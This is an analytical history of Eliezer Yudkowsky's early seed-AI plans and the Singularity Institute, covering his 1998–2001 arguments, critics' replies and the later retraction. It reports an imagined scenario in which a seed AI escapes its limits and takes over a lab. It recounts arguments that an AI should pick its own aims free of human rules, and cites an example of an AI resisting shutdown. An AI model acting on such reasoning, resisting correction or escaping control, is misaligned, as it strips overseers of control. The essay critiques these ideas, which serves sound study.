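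Volunteers would write many of the domdules and test the code, but he thought anyone working full-time should have a salary if the institute could afford one. He argued that a project that depends on willpower burns out its programmers and has nothing in reserve when something goes wrong. He had little patience for romanticizing garage start-ups and was more impressed by people who planned well enough to avoid sixteen-hour days.

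Yudkowsky saw the public mainly as a source of recruits. He guessed that one reader in a thousand would become a helpful supporter, or perhaps one in a hundred if the audience already liked futuristic technology. He thought introductory articles could leave out the most startling ideas but must not say anything a reader would later regard as a lie. He was hostile to government regulation of AI, which he treated as an obstacle to the project.

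### The last day, as he pictured it

Yudkowsky had already imagined the project's end in *The next 100 months*, a message he sent on October 18, 1999. The message is a timeline he hoped for, and its first entry, for 1999 to 2007, is "Nothing much happens." By 2007, people everywhere donate their computers' spare processing time to a charity on the eighth of each month, a custom the Singularity Institute started. In January 2008, the institute asks for that day's computer time and announces that it will test an AI. An opposing group complains, but the press is bored with the subject.

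On January 8 the seed AI starts running. At 9 a.m. on the American East Coast, it gets past whatever has been limiting it and begins to rewrite itself wholesale. Only the people in one room at the institute can see this. At 10 a.m. it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement and makes an assembler, one of the self-copying machines that Drexler had proposed. By 11 a.m. the assemblers are spreading through the atmosphere. At 2 p.m., with "No fuss. No mess. No time to panic," the Singularity happens everywhere.

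A rise this fast, in hours, days or weeks, is now called a hard takeoff, or "foom". In the plan, Yudkowsky argued for expecting one. Evolution produced human intelligence without help from the minds it was improving, whereas a seed AI would use its own intelligence to improve itself. He saw no reason for the AI's progress to level off where evolution had. But it could still level off somewhere else, even below human ability, and he had no measurements that ruled this out. If the program stopped improving near the human level, he wrote, the institute would have to announce it and hope for the best.

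Bryan Moss, a member of the list, was more interested in the first line of the timeline. Between 1999 and 2007, he pointed out, Yudkowsky would have to start the institute, write the software, and do something impressive enough that people would donate their computers. "It's the mundane stuff leading up to the cool stuff that really counts," he wrote. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant that no technology would disturb the world order in those years. He admitted that a project that is too secretive doesn't get the resources it needs.

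Moss also doubted that people would donate computing time to the Singularity Institute if they could sell it to help pay their mortgages. Yudkowsky agreed and suggested alternatives, such as persuading people to use the time to improve AIs on their own machines. By the time he published the plan, he had given up on running the seed AI across the internet, largely because such a public event might attract opposition. He had decided to rent a supercomputer instead, which made the project depend more on funders and less on the public.

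### Engineers over the board

Yudkowsky described what he called his nightmare scenario, set just before that final run. The seed AI works and is almost ready to run, and the engineers tell the institute's board of directors. The directors are donors who thought the Singularity "sounded cool" but never really believed in it. They lose their nerve, or demand rules for the AI like the Three Laws from Isaac Asimov's robot fiction, which Yudkowsky considered unworkable.

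California law made this harder to avoid, because staff could hold no more than 49% of the seats on a nonprofit's board, and he and the other person he most wanted as a director would probably both be on the staff. He wanted at least a majority of the directors to take the Singularity seriously. But he didn't want even a sympathetic board to decide how to program the AI, and he objected just as strongly to a vote by his supporters or the whole planet.

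He thought the engineers who would normally make such a decision should make this one too, despite its importance. Whoever knew the most about the seed AI would have the final say. That person might not share his philosophy, but he accepted this because someone who understood the machine well was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". He conceded that engineers could make mistakes, but thought politicizing the question would be worse.

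To protect the engineers, he proposed to make it easy for them to leave. Their contracts would let them resign together and join another organization without penalty. The code was open, so they could take it. The institute would publish its accounts, and he wanted it to publish everyone's salary too. Departing staff could also take private information such as lists of donors, though he suggested that ten or more of them might have to ask together for the most sensitive material. The board could still hire, fire and pay people from day to day, but if it interfered with the seed AI, the engineers could threaten to leave and start a new institute.

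The threat was weaker than it sounds, because the engineers would need at least one major donor to go with them, especially if they had to rent a supercomputer. These arrangements also deal only with a timid board stopping competent engineers. If the engineers were wrong about their own program, a director who noticed would have trouble stopping them. Yudkowsky's test does not help much here, since people who make a fatal mistake usually don't think they are doing anything suicidal.

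Publishing the code also meant that other people could take it. Yudkowsky saw this mostly as a commercial problem, since a software company might create its own incompatible version of Flare. He wasn't worried that somebody would build an inferior AI from his ideas, because he thought anyone bright enough to do so without his help was bright enough to decide what to do with it. But if the project published a working Aicore, a rival could build on it without being that bright.

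## 1996–2003: The argument for building without safeguards, and its retraction

In his January 2000 plan, Yudkowsky worried that a nervous board would demand rules for the seed AI just before its final run. He thought such rules would do harm. Since 1996 he had been urging people to build a superintelligence as fast as they could, and he came to argue that they should let it choose its own aims. In *Sites*, a November message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, announced an essay whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

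By the end of 1998 his argument had four premises:

1. Greater intelligence brings better morality. A mind far smarter than ours will work out what is right and do it.
2. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If it has none, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility drops out of the calculation. If it has one, people need a superintelligence to find it.
3. Rules that people impose on a self-modifying mind will not hold, and imposing them may drive it insane.
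4. If AI waits, nanotechnological war will come first and may kill everyone.

Yudkowsky called our treatment by superintelligent machines "a fifty-fifty coinflip", in a passage that Billy Brown, another member of the list, quoted in March 1999. Yudkowsky expected such a machine to do what was right, but he wasn't sure that this included keeping people alive. When Bostrom suggested that people should make sure the machines were kind to them, whether or not that was moral, Yudkowsky replied on December 6, 1998, that this would be as immoral as torturing children to death. Paul Hughes, who also wrote to the list, took the opposite view and said he would abandon logic if it somehow prevented him from surviving.

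### Intelligence and goodness

Yudkowsky later traced the first premise to arguments with his parents. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled questioning Judaism as a boy and hearing that he would understand when he had more experience. His parents often told him that maturity and wisdom mattered more than intelligence, and he decided that people who said this didn't understand intelligence. He had worked out his own ethics by reasoning, and he thought it obvious that a chimpanzee could not follow the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about when to cooperate. So when someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question for his parents' cliché and dismissed it.

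In a December 2004 message to the SL4 list, he still held that the cliché was false about people. His mistake had been to apply the point to machines. A clever person who becomes kinder by thinking hard usually starts with some sympathy for others, which the thinking extends, so we can infer little from such people about a mind that starts with no sympathy.

Several people on the list saw the gap at the time. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognize good and bad, but he considered whether it would act on that knowledge a separate question. Dan Fabulich argued that a superintelligence would judge every moral claim from the perspective it had developed, and might not arrive at the correct view. Hal Finney, who had doubted the codic cortex, described a moral system as a procedure for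 ranking actions. He wrote that there are infinitely many such procedures and asked how we could single out the absolute one. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know whether an absolute one existed, and hoped for an explanation "on the level from which you and I look like goldfish".

His comparison between moral and physical facts is the strongest support for the premise. If there are moral facts, a mind that is good at finding facts should find them, but it could then carry on as before. Omohundro (2008) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off and takes resources from other people, because both help it win at chess. Learning that people object would not change its goal. Yudkowsky admitted to Bostrom that if superintelligences weren't bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying it, which would reveal a bad answer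 too late for anyone to use it.

### The expected-utility argument

Yudkowsky distrusted his own wish to survive, which he regarded as a set of instructions from evolution. He wanted a goal that followed from logic alone. On December 2, 1998, he called the Singularity his "root supergoal" and challenged anyone to derive a goal in fewer steps without assuming the conclusion.

The derivation uses expected utility, in which the value of an action is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life has a meaning that holds for every mind. If it does, building a superintelligence is worth 100 and waiting is worth 20. If it doesn't, everything is worth zero. Then:

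Building: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

Waiting: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2

Building has the higher total, and it still would if the chance of a meaning were one in a million, because both totals shrink in proportion. This part of the arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't depend on the "no meaning" outcomes being worth zero. As Yudkowsky noted in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), the argument works just as well if everything is equally meaningful. A case doesn't affect the decision if it gives every choice the same value, whatever that value is. If every outcome in the "no meaning" case is worth 100, for example, the totals become 100 and 92, and the gap is still 8.

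The flaw is in the value of 100 for building, which relies on the first premise, that the superintelligence will act on the meaning of life once it has found it. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that it will, and that building is otherwise worth nothing. Then, if life has a meaning, building is worth 10 and waiting is still worth 20. The possibility that life has no meaning still doesn't affect the comparison, so waiting is now the better choice.

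The argument also leaves out a case. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" are not the only possibilities. His goals might be real and matter to him without mattering to anyone else. If a machine took him apart for spare parts, the machine could rate this as good and he could rate it as bad, and both would be correct. This case doesn't drop out, because it gives building and waiting very different values:

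| Case | Probability | Value of building | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life has one meaning for every mind | 10% | 100 | 20 |
| Nothing matters | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Values are real but differ between minds | 40% | −100 | 50 |
| Expected value | | −30 | 22 |

These numbers are invented, and more hopeful ones would make building the better choice. But someone now has to estimate how likely the machine is to harm people and how much that matters, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Alejandro Dubrovsky had raised a similar objection in December 1998. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no such case that was both as plausible as a single morality and strongly against the Singularity, which may have been his honest estimate but was not a logical argument.

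Bostrom disputed the claim that nobody knows what is right. He wrote that everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some moral truths, one of them may be that people now alive should have a chance to survive, in which case it matters how and when someone builds the machine. Yudkowsky was willing to say only that such torture was "with at least 90% probability, not right", though he added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer.

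In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the neatness of the argument had done further damage. Because he believed he had proved that he could ignore the "no meaning" case, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" rigorously. He had been good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but hadn't looked as hard for flaws in his own.

### Why he expected rules to fail

*Coding a Transhuman AI* included a "Prime Directive" that programmers should never give an AI arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals. Yudkowsky called such a goal a "coercion" and tested for one by asking whether the AI could have thought of the goal by pure logic. In September 1998 he wrote that a goal that failed this test would drive the AI insane, however wonderful it was for humans. The Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick asked how a mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would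 regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky restated the directive as "No damn coercions and no damn lies" and said he had never claimed it was achievable, only that people should try.

He gave Bostrom an example of what could go wrong. Suppose the programmers order the machine to value human survival but define "human" too rigidly. The machine might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. He thought errors in the starting goals would either cancel out or grow, and that if they grew, nobody could predict the result. He estimated a 1% chance that coercions would produce a paradise where the alternative was extermination.

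Bostrom (1998) thought that careful design could reduce this risk, for instance by building a moral system that let people overrule the machine's other laws by a democratic vote. He also argued that valuing human survival was a precaution that required little sacrifice. In his view, the universe had enough resources for a few humans who didn't want to become something else, and if human life turned out to have great moral value, letting a machine destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard before it picked up speed and getting into the driver's seat.

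*Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999) contains the most careful defense of the third premise. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs built to the same design. Bostrom's AI starts with the goal of maximizing joy, with no reason attached. Yudkowsky's AI reaches its goals through a chain of reasoning, and its precautions, such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans", also come with reasons. At first the two make the same choices. Then each redesigns its goal system. Yudkowsky's AI can translate its reasoning into the new system and derive its goals again. Bostrom's AI has only the bare goal to translate, so it may take the goal for a leftover from bad programming and drop it.

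That day, Yudkowsky had realized that his design didn't need a separate goal system. A week earlier, he wrote, the redesign would have taken him completely by surprise. Such surprises are a good reason not to depend on one fixed piece of code, but they don't show that a goal supplied by people must disappear. An AI that wants to maximize joy has a reason to check that its next version will want the same thing, because otherwise there will be less joy. Omohundro argues that goal-driven systems will generally try to preserve their goals for this reason. By 2004 Yudkowsky had moved a long way toward this view, writing in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that keeping a well-specified aim fixed through self-modification was "relatively straightforward" in theory.

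His objection is stronger against rules that conflict with the AI's goals. A system pursuing its goal will treat such a rule as an obstacle, much as Eurisko's heuristics could have rewritten any safeguard that Lenat left them able to modify. Yudkowsky's design did include some precautions. An unpublished section, which he quoted in March 1999, gave the AI several of them as items of knowledge, including that a human should review any tampering with the goal system. He expected the AI to follow this advice because it understood the reasons. The advice would have no effect on an AI that was indifferent to those reasons.

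### "Why build a seed AI?"

On December 7, 1998, Brown (1998) agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on a self-modifying mind. But he drew the opposite conclusion, asking why anyone would build something so dangerous if the constraints would not last.

"Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists," Yudkowsky replied the same day. He wrote that if nuclear war didn't kill everyone in 2000, a few years later they would be killed by "grey goo", self-copying nanomachines that consume everything around them. He said he couldn't even try to slow nanotechnology down, because that would put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, an American company. In his view, someone was going to build a seed AI eventually, so the key safety question was who would build it and when. His concern about who built it fits badly with his first premise, because if any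 superintelligence ends up doing what is right, it makes little difference who builds it.

The plan of 2000 used Yudkowsky's estimates that nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 and AI in about 2020. He estimated 2040 for copying human minds into computers. Each date assumed that progress continued at its current rate and that neither of the other technologies arrived first. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He thought a determined effort could bring AI forward by ten years but could not bring mind copying forward by thirty.

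He expected war because nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limits of nuclear weapons. Governments would rush to develop them and use them for blackmail or attack, while individuals tried to steal them. He admitted he found it hard to picture the specific steps. In case nanotechnology came first, he wanted to design survival stations in space and a "brute-force" seed AI, which would stay switched off until nanotechnology supplied computers fast enough to make up for the AI's lack of intelligence. With the species at stake, he didn't think people should be picky about the kind of Singularity they got.

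When Hughes asked why a slower path wouldn't work, Yudkowsky answered that as technology advances, it takes fewer resources to bring about a Singularity or destroy the world, until one person with nanotechnology can do either. He argued that even if a small group held all the technology, it would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. Delay, in his view, would remove none of the risks and would expose people to them for longer.

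Brown found grey goo implausible. He wrote that even a fairly specialized assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the others. In 1999 he gave people a very good chance of surviving without an early seed AI. Den Otter, who wanted to reach superintelligence by gradually enhancing humans, disagreed with Yudkowsky and thought AI was more dangerous than nanotechnology. In March 1999 he wrote that nanotechnology was fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and he compared the two threats to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". Yudkowsky had already told him that enhancing humans was too slow, with at least a decade between rounds of enhancement, and that the first enhanced humans would simply build AIs.

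As of December 2026, nobody has built Drexler's assembler, and AI has become powerful without it. The fourth premise was therefore wrong about the order of events, although Yudkowsky could not have known this in 1998. Even on his own figures, the premise was a weak reason for haste. If building now gives an even chance of a good outcome and each year of waiting carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, a year's delay is still worthwhile when the extra work raises the chance of a good outcome to at least 53%, since 95% of 53% is slightly more than 50%. Bostrom had made this point without numbers when he wrote that waiting a year would be right if it dramatically improved everyone's chances of survival. Yudkowsky agreed that the odds mattered far more than the date, but he thought attempts to build in safety were futile, so he expected a year of them to gain nothing.

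Brown himself proposed building a tool. He would keep most of Yudkowsky's design but give the AI one goal at a time, so that it stopped when it had finished. It would lack full self-awareness and could not change its own code while running, but it could write other programs, including better AIs. Yudkowsky objected that a program can hardly solve complicated problems without forming its own goals along the way, and that Eurisko would "collapse in a heap" if it couldn't watch and improve itself. He saw a basic trade-off between usefulness and predictability. The next day Brown suggested building a few limited parts first and selling the one that wrote code to pay for the rest of the research. In his plan thirteen months later, Yudkowsky proposed to finance AI in much the same way.

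The coding tools that AI companies now sell fit Brown's description fairly well. They write and modify other programs, and the companies retrain them between releases. The companies have also let them do more and more unsupervised because that makes them more useful, which supports Yudkowsky's point about the trade-off.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

By June 2001 Yudkowsky had given up the idea that an AI would become moral without being designed to. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a work of about 280 pages, he accepted that an AI's designers have to work out what goals it should have and how it will keep them. In one of his examples, an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. It does this because its goal leaves out everything else people care about, not because it is stupid or malicious.

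He still rejected fixed laws like Asimov's. He wanted the AI to treat its stated goals as an imperfect description of what its programmers meant, and their corrections as information about what the description had missed. This would give the AI a reason to accept corrections that an AI with a fixed goal would have reason to resist. He had kept the idea that goals should come with reasons, but dropped the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find the same ones. This answered most of Bostrom's objection, but left the programmers with the harder problem of making a machine care about what they meant.

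The plan to build a seed AI remained. Yudkowsky argued against relinquishment, the proposal that people give up dangerous technologies altogether. He preferred that they selectively support projects that worked on Friendliness. Drexler wrote in an endorsement that the book had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. Yudkowsky still regarded Friendliness as a small part of the project and thought he could finish that part on the way.

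### Late 2002

Yudkowsky dated the larger change to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that a new understanding of optimization, the search for results that score well on some measure, had led him to conclude that his 1997 proposals would have killed everyone, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything.

He decided not to say that he had almost destroyed the world, because he thought that would exaggerate his importance. He also didn't excuse himself for having no code to run, because he had fully intended to write it. He had accepted in 2001 that Friendliness was a problem, but he hadn't believed emotionally that he could fail at it. He compared himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. He now resolved to say "I'm not ready", and not to proceed until he positively knew that it was safe.

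Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the events, and he warned in the companion essay that he didn't trust his memory of his old arguments. The messages from 1998 and 1999 largely confirm his description of what he used to believe, but his word is the main evidence for when and why he changed his mind. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and was undecided about his writing from 2002 and 2003. He did not give up on building an AI. In December 2002 he wrote that he would also like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, if anyone would pay at least $100 million a year for it, but that too few people cared.

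Yudkowsky wrote that saying "I'm not ready to write code" lowered a researcher's standing, because people in AGI judged one another by their programs. A researcher with code had something to show, even if it wasn't intelligent, and one who was ready to start as soon as the money arrived got some credit too. But one who intended to build an AGI, couldn't yet do it, and was trying to find out how had nothing to set him apart from the six billion other people who couldn't build one either. Yudkowsky admitted that he had shared this attitude and that it had made him reluctant to stop, though he thought it mattered more that he had never really believed a mistake could kill him.

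In the comments under the essay, one reader compared Yudkowsky to someone who spends a lifetime thinking about how to write the Great American Novel before starting it. Another replied that this sounds a lot better if a bad novel could destroy the world. Ben Goertzel, who led an AGI project and later attacked the institute's fears as its "Scary Idea", wrote that the position was not unusual, since many academics do theoretical AI research, but he doubted that theory alone would produce a breakthrough. Yudkowsky asked him to name a theorist who still meant to eventually build an AGI, because he thought most had given up that aim.

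Yudkowsky also concluded that even the best project could be unsafe. AGI builders often told him that if they stopped to work on safety, someone who cared less would win, and he had once said the same. But survival depends on whether the winner's machine is safe, not on how it compares with its rivals. A bridge that can carry only ten tons will collapse under forty, even if it is the best design on offer. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve". Comparing projects still matters, however, if somebody is going to build one of these machines whatever he does.

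### Shane Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, pressed this point in the comments. As he understood it, Yudkowsky meant to find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness and only then build a powerful AGI. Legg thought that anyone working without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected that finding the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so someone else would build one before Yudkowsky did.

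Yudkowsky replied that working on Friendliness meant working on AGI with large parts of the design space ruled out as unstable, rather than finishing a separate module before the AI. Legg answered that this strengthened his case, because Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many around the world and was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Unless it built AGI first, he argued, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Legg aimed to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since that was likely to be the one that mattered.

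Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Legg said that most of the AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AGI safety was nuts, and that he would rather have a machine that would probably kill everyone than one that almost certainly would. If a carelessly built machine has a 1% chance of turning out well and a more carefully built one has a 10% chance, building the safer one first makes survival ten times as likely.

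Nesov doubted that a partial effort would raise the chance at all. He compared Friendliness to a secret key of 150 bits. Someone who knows 100 bits and finds ten more at the last minute still has about a trillion keys to try. If safety works like this, Legg's more careful machine is no better than the careless one. But the only evidence Nesov gave that it does was the complexity of human values. Developers now measure how often their models misbehave and try to reduce the rate, so some kinds of safety come in degrees. No one yet knows whether a low rate would be enough in a system far more capable than its makers.

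Legg was right about the race, since Yudkowsky's institute never built a seed AI and much larger organizations built the systems that now lead the field. Yudkowsky replied that he had to put rivals and time pressure out of his mind to see what the problem required. This may be good advice for a researcher, but it doesn't speed up the research. Legg's claim that a group has little effect unless it finishes first is weaker. As another commenter pointed out, if one group solved Friendliness while another built an AGI, they might be able to combine the results.

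Yudkowsky did offer one reason for hope, in reply to a commenter who posted as Yvain. Yvain had argued that a careful project should stop its safety research at the last moment when it could still beat its competitors, and wondered whether Yudkowsky simply thought little of those competitors. Yudkowsky answered that anyone able enough to succeed would soon see the danger and slow down, because he thought that beyond a certain level of ability nobody could "still be that stupid". He wrote that in 2000 he had been about as capable as anyone could be while still charging ahead, and that in 2002 he had kept going for less than four months after finishing *Levels of Organization*.

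A later commenter objected that intelligent people can differ in what risks they accept with other people's lives, and can work for institutions that push them to go ahead. Later events fit this objection much better than the hope it answered. Legg, for example, took the danger seriously in 2008 and helped found a company to build AGI in 2010.

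## 2000–2013: The institute's plan to build with a small private team

In January 2000, Yudkowsky argued that only an industry could write enough code for a mind, but he gave up this argument within eight months. On July 27, he founded the Singularity Institute with internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. He had marked large parts of his plan obsolete by September 1, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

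In a note at the top of the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute no longer intended to develop its AI as open source. The timeline now consisted only of three stages of a seed AI, designed by "a private research team". He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he now expected.

The main reason he gave was better theory. The second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, from May 2000, had convinced him that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought. When he announced the paper in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he expected to extend it considerably, and he had no program that tested its claims. In the original plan, he had accused earlier AI researchers of adopting theories of the mind that made small projects look sufficient. His own theory now made a small project look sufficient to him.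 The theory could still have been right, but nothing outside it supported the change of plan.

The institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it kept this wording through 2006. It began accepting donations in April 2001, after it became a tax-exempt charity. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute was analyzing seed AI and Friendly AI, but in the long term meant to design, develop and teach the seed AI itself.

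### "Where is the beef?"

In January 2001 Yudkowsky mentioned on the Extropians list that he had moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, was delighted. He thought he remembered Yudkowsky previously estimating 2035, when Fehlinger would be 83. He asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on a breakthrough in software or in hardware.

Yudkowsky replied that he used to picture the human race networking all its computers to run a seed AI, but had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network". A Beowulf network is a cluster of ordinary PCs connected to work on one problem. Nineteen months earlier, he had told the same list that he needed to make sure there was an internet that could run the AI and a community of programmers who could code it.

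He also thought nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. And he had started asking when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. That date is earlier than a best guess for the Singularity itself, so 2008 was partly a planning date. His range still went up to 2020.

Samantha Atkins, a software engineer on the list, asked where he had written any of this up. She wanted to see the plans for development, funding and staff, and evidence for his claims about computing power, preferably reviewed by other people.

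Yudkowsky answered that he had said he *thought* he knew how to do it, a weaker claim than he had made the day before. He had no detailed design, money or engineers yet, but he considered himself visibly closer to the first line of code than he had been two years earlier. He described four steps: the institute would get its tax exemption, he would make the design detailed enough for very intelligent engineers to start on, the institute would raise the money and find the engineers, and then it would hire them.

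Another member of the list thought Samantha Atkins was being too hard on a man who had only explained his personal estimate. She replied that a project meant to deliver so much in seven years needed visible engineering before anyone could count on it. She also asked how he would make the design detailed enough. She suggested that he work out the order and size of the later steps while he waited, since he would need those figures to know how much money to raise. She wrote that he was betting his strategy on these arguments and that the responsibility wasn't his alone.

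Her question about the second step was the important one. The institute completed the first step three months later, but ten years after that, its staff said they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI.

### How much computing the plan needed

Yudkowsky had estimated that matching a human mind would take 10^17 operations a second, which he expected to be available in 2025. In the January exchange he cut the figure to between 10^13 and 10^14.

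Yudkowsky's argument starts from the slowness of neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second. A person who answers a question in half a second has time for only about a hundred steps in a row, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A faster machine could do many of them one after another, with much less total work. Yudkowsky compared the brain's situation to running a spreadsheet on a 200-hertz processor, which would also need massive parallel power.

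A fast machine can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names with about 20 comparisons, by repeatedly checking the middle name and discarding the half that can't contain the target. A machine with time for only one step has to compare all million names at once, which is 50,000 times as much work. Speed doesn't reduce the work of adding up a million numbers, because both machines have to do about a million additions.

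So the saving depends on how much of the brain's work resembles the first job. If 1% of it resembles the second job, that 1% takes 10^15 operations a second, ten times Yudkowsky's higher new figure. To save three orders of magnitude, at least 99.9% of the work has to shrink. He offered no measurement of how much would. When Samantha Atkins asked for evidence, he said that he wasn't making a career out of the argument and had picked the one that seemed best.

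The new figures were still large. Brian Atkins, writing as the institute's director, expected 2-gigahertz chips by the end of 2001. If such a chip does one operation per tick, these are the numbers of PCs the different estimates require:

| Estimate for a human-level mind | Operations a second | PCs at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's old figure | 10^17 | 50 million |
| Cut by three orders of magnitude | 10^14 | 50,000 |
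| Cut by four orders of magnitude | 10^13 | 5,000 |

At $1,000 a machine, the last two clusters would cost $50 million and $5 million. The nuclear-weapons computer that Bostrom mentioned in the late 1990s was designed to do about 3 trillion operations a second. If that speed had doubled twice by 2001, the world's best supercomputer would have just exceeded the lowest of the three estimates.

Brian Atkins wasn't worried, because he expected desktop chips of about 20 gigahertz by 2008. Chips that fast would have cut the clusters to 5,000 and 500 machines. Instead, clock speeds stalled below 4 gigahertz in the middle of the decade, although chips kept getting faster in other ways.

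Yudkowsky also had a better reason to think a cluster might be enough. A seed AI was supposed to start out "dumber than human", so it wouldn't need a human's computing power at first. If it could start with a hundredth of that, the new estimates fall to between 50 and 500 PCs of 2001, which a small organization could conceivably own. The seed would then have to make itself much more efficient by rewriting itself, or earn its makers the money for more machines. Nobody knew how little computing power a mind could have and still be able to improve itself, so nobody knew whether it would take 50 PCs or 50 million.

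### Few people, but brilliant ones

In July 2001, a list member who posted as Reason asked why the institute didn't put its project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers work on open-source programs. Reason said ten or twenty part-time people could already be writing code. Yudkowsky said he used to plan that way but had changed his mind after reading Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote about how open source works.

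He had three reasons. First, open source works best when people already understand what they are making, as with Linux, which was not the first system of its kind. Second, an open-source project is hard to start without a running program that does something cool, and a general intelligence might need a great deal of code before it did anything. Third, open source suits loosely connected volunteers, whereas an AI would need "a very tightly knit team", especially at the beginning. The institute might still open up the development of its tools.

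Reason replied that once the institute had a high-level design, it could keep dividing the work until each piece was small enough to code. Yudkowsky doubted that a mind could be divided so neatly. He was willing to give well-defined pieces to part-time volunteers inside a closed project, but he thought everyone else on the team would need deep understanding and continuous creativity, because the problem would expand as they tried to solve it.

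These are good objections to his own plan of 2000, but they support a close team better than a small one. If the problem keeps expanding, the work grows too. He had said eighteen months earlier that no single project had the resources for it, so he needed the theory to make up for the shortfall.

Around 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a recruitment page, *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer*, that described a trade-off between the depth of the theory, the time available, and the number and talent of the people. He argued that with a deep enough theory, a project can finish sooner and with fewer people because they waste less effort on useless code, but each of them has to be brilliant to understand the theory. The industry he had once wanted could have used thousands of competent programmers, but the private team needed a handful of people so good that, by his account, the best programmers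 on the planet might not qualify.

Yudkowsky also told applicants that they would probably work in Java, a popular commercial programming language. A LessWrong reader later compared this to solemnly announcing that you will buy your time machine supplies at Target. Yudkowsky explained that he had wanted something fast and well tested and had expected a much larger program, but by the time of this explanation he had decided that AI was "not a coding problem".

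The trade-off between theory and programmers may not favor a small team. Yudkowsky offered no way to measure the depth of a theory, so he couldn't calculate how many people it replaced. He was also relying on theory to reduce the number of programmers needed, and he was the only one supplying it. If he was wrong about the theory, a small, brilliant team would have less time and labor to correct the mistake than a large one.

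The institute also had trouble finding brilliant people. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He said he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. The institute canceled Flare the same year.

In a 2001 passage preserved in Boys Who Cried AI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an archive of AI predictions, Yudkowsky guessed that the final stage of the seed AI would go critical "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". He later explained that he produced ranges like this by taking his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and widening it until earlier or later dates seemed unlikely. The forecast depended on his own project. In September 1999, he had predicted that other researchers would reach that point by 2020 if he wasn't leading the work.

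### What the money bought

Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the institute's first money. From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research. It appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004 and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000. According to Timelines, he became an important donor with this campaign.

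In 2000 Yudkowsky correctly predicted that rich people in Silicon Valley would fund the institute. *SIAI An Examination*, a LessWrong member's 2011 analysis of the institute's tax filings, lists three donors who gave a total of $323,000 in 2007: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts.

Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff that February. They told him they spent about $500,000 a year and had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, of which Thiel gave $250,000. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. A program for visiting fellows cost another $15,000 a month.

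The staff estimate was a little low. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a collection of figures from the tax filings, gives these totals:

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |

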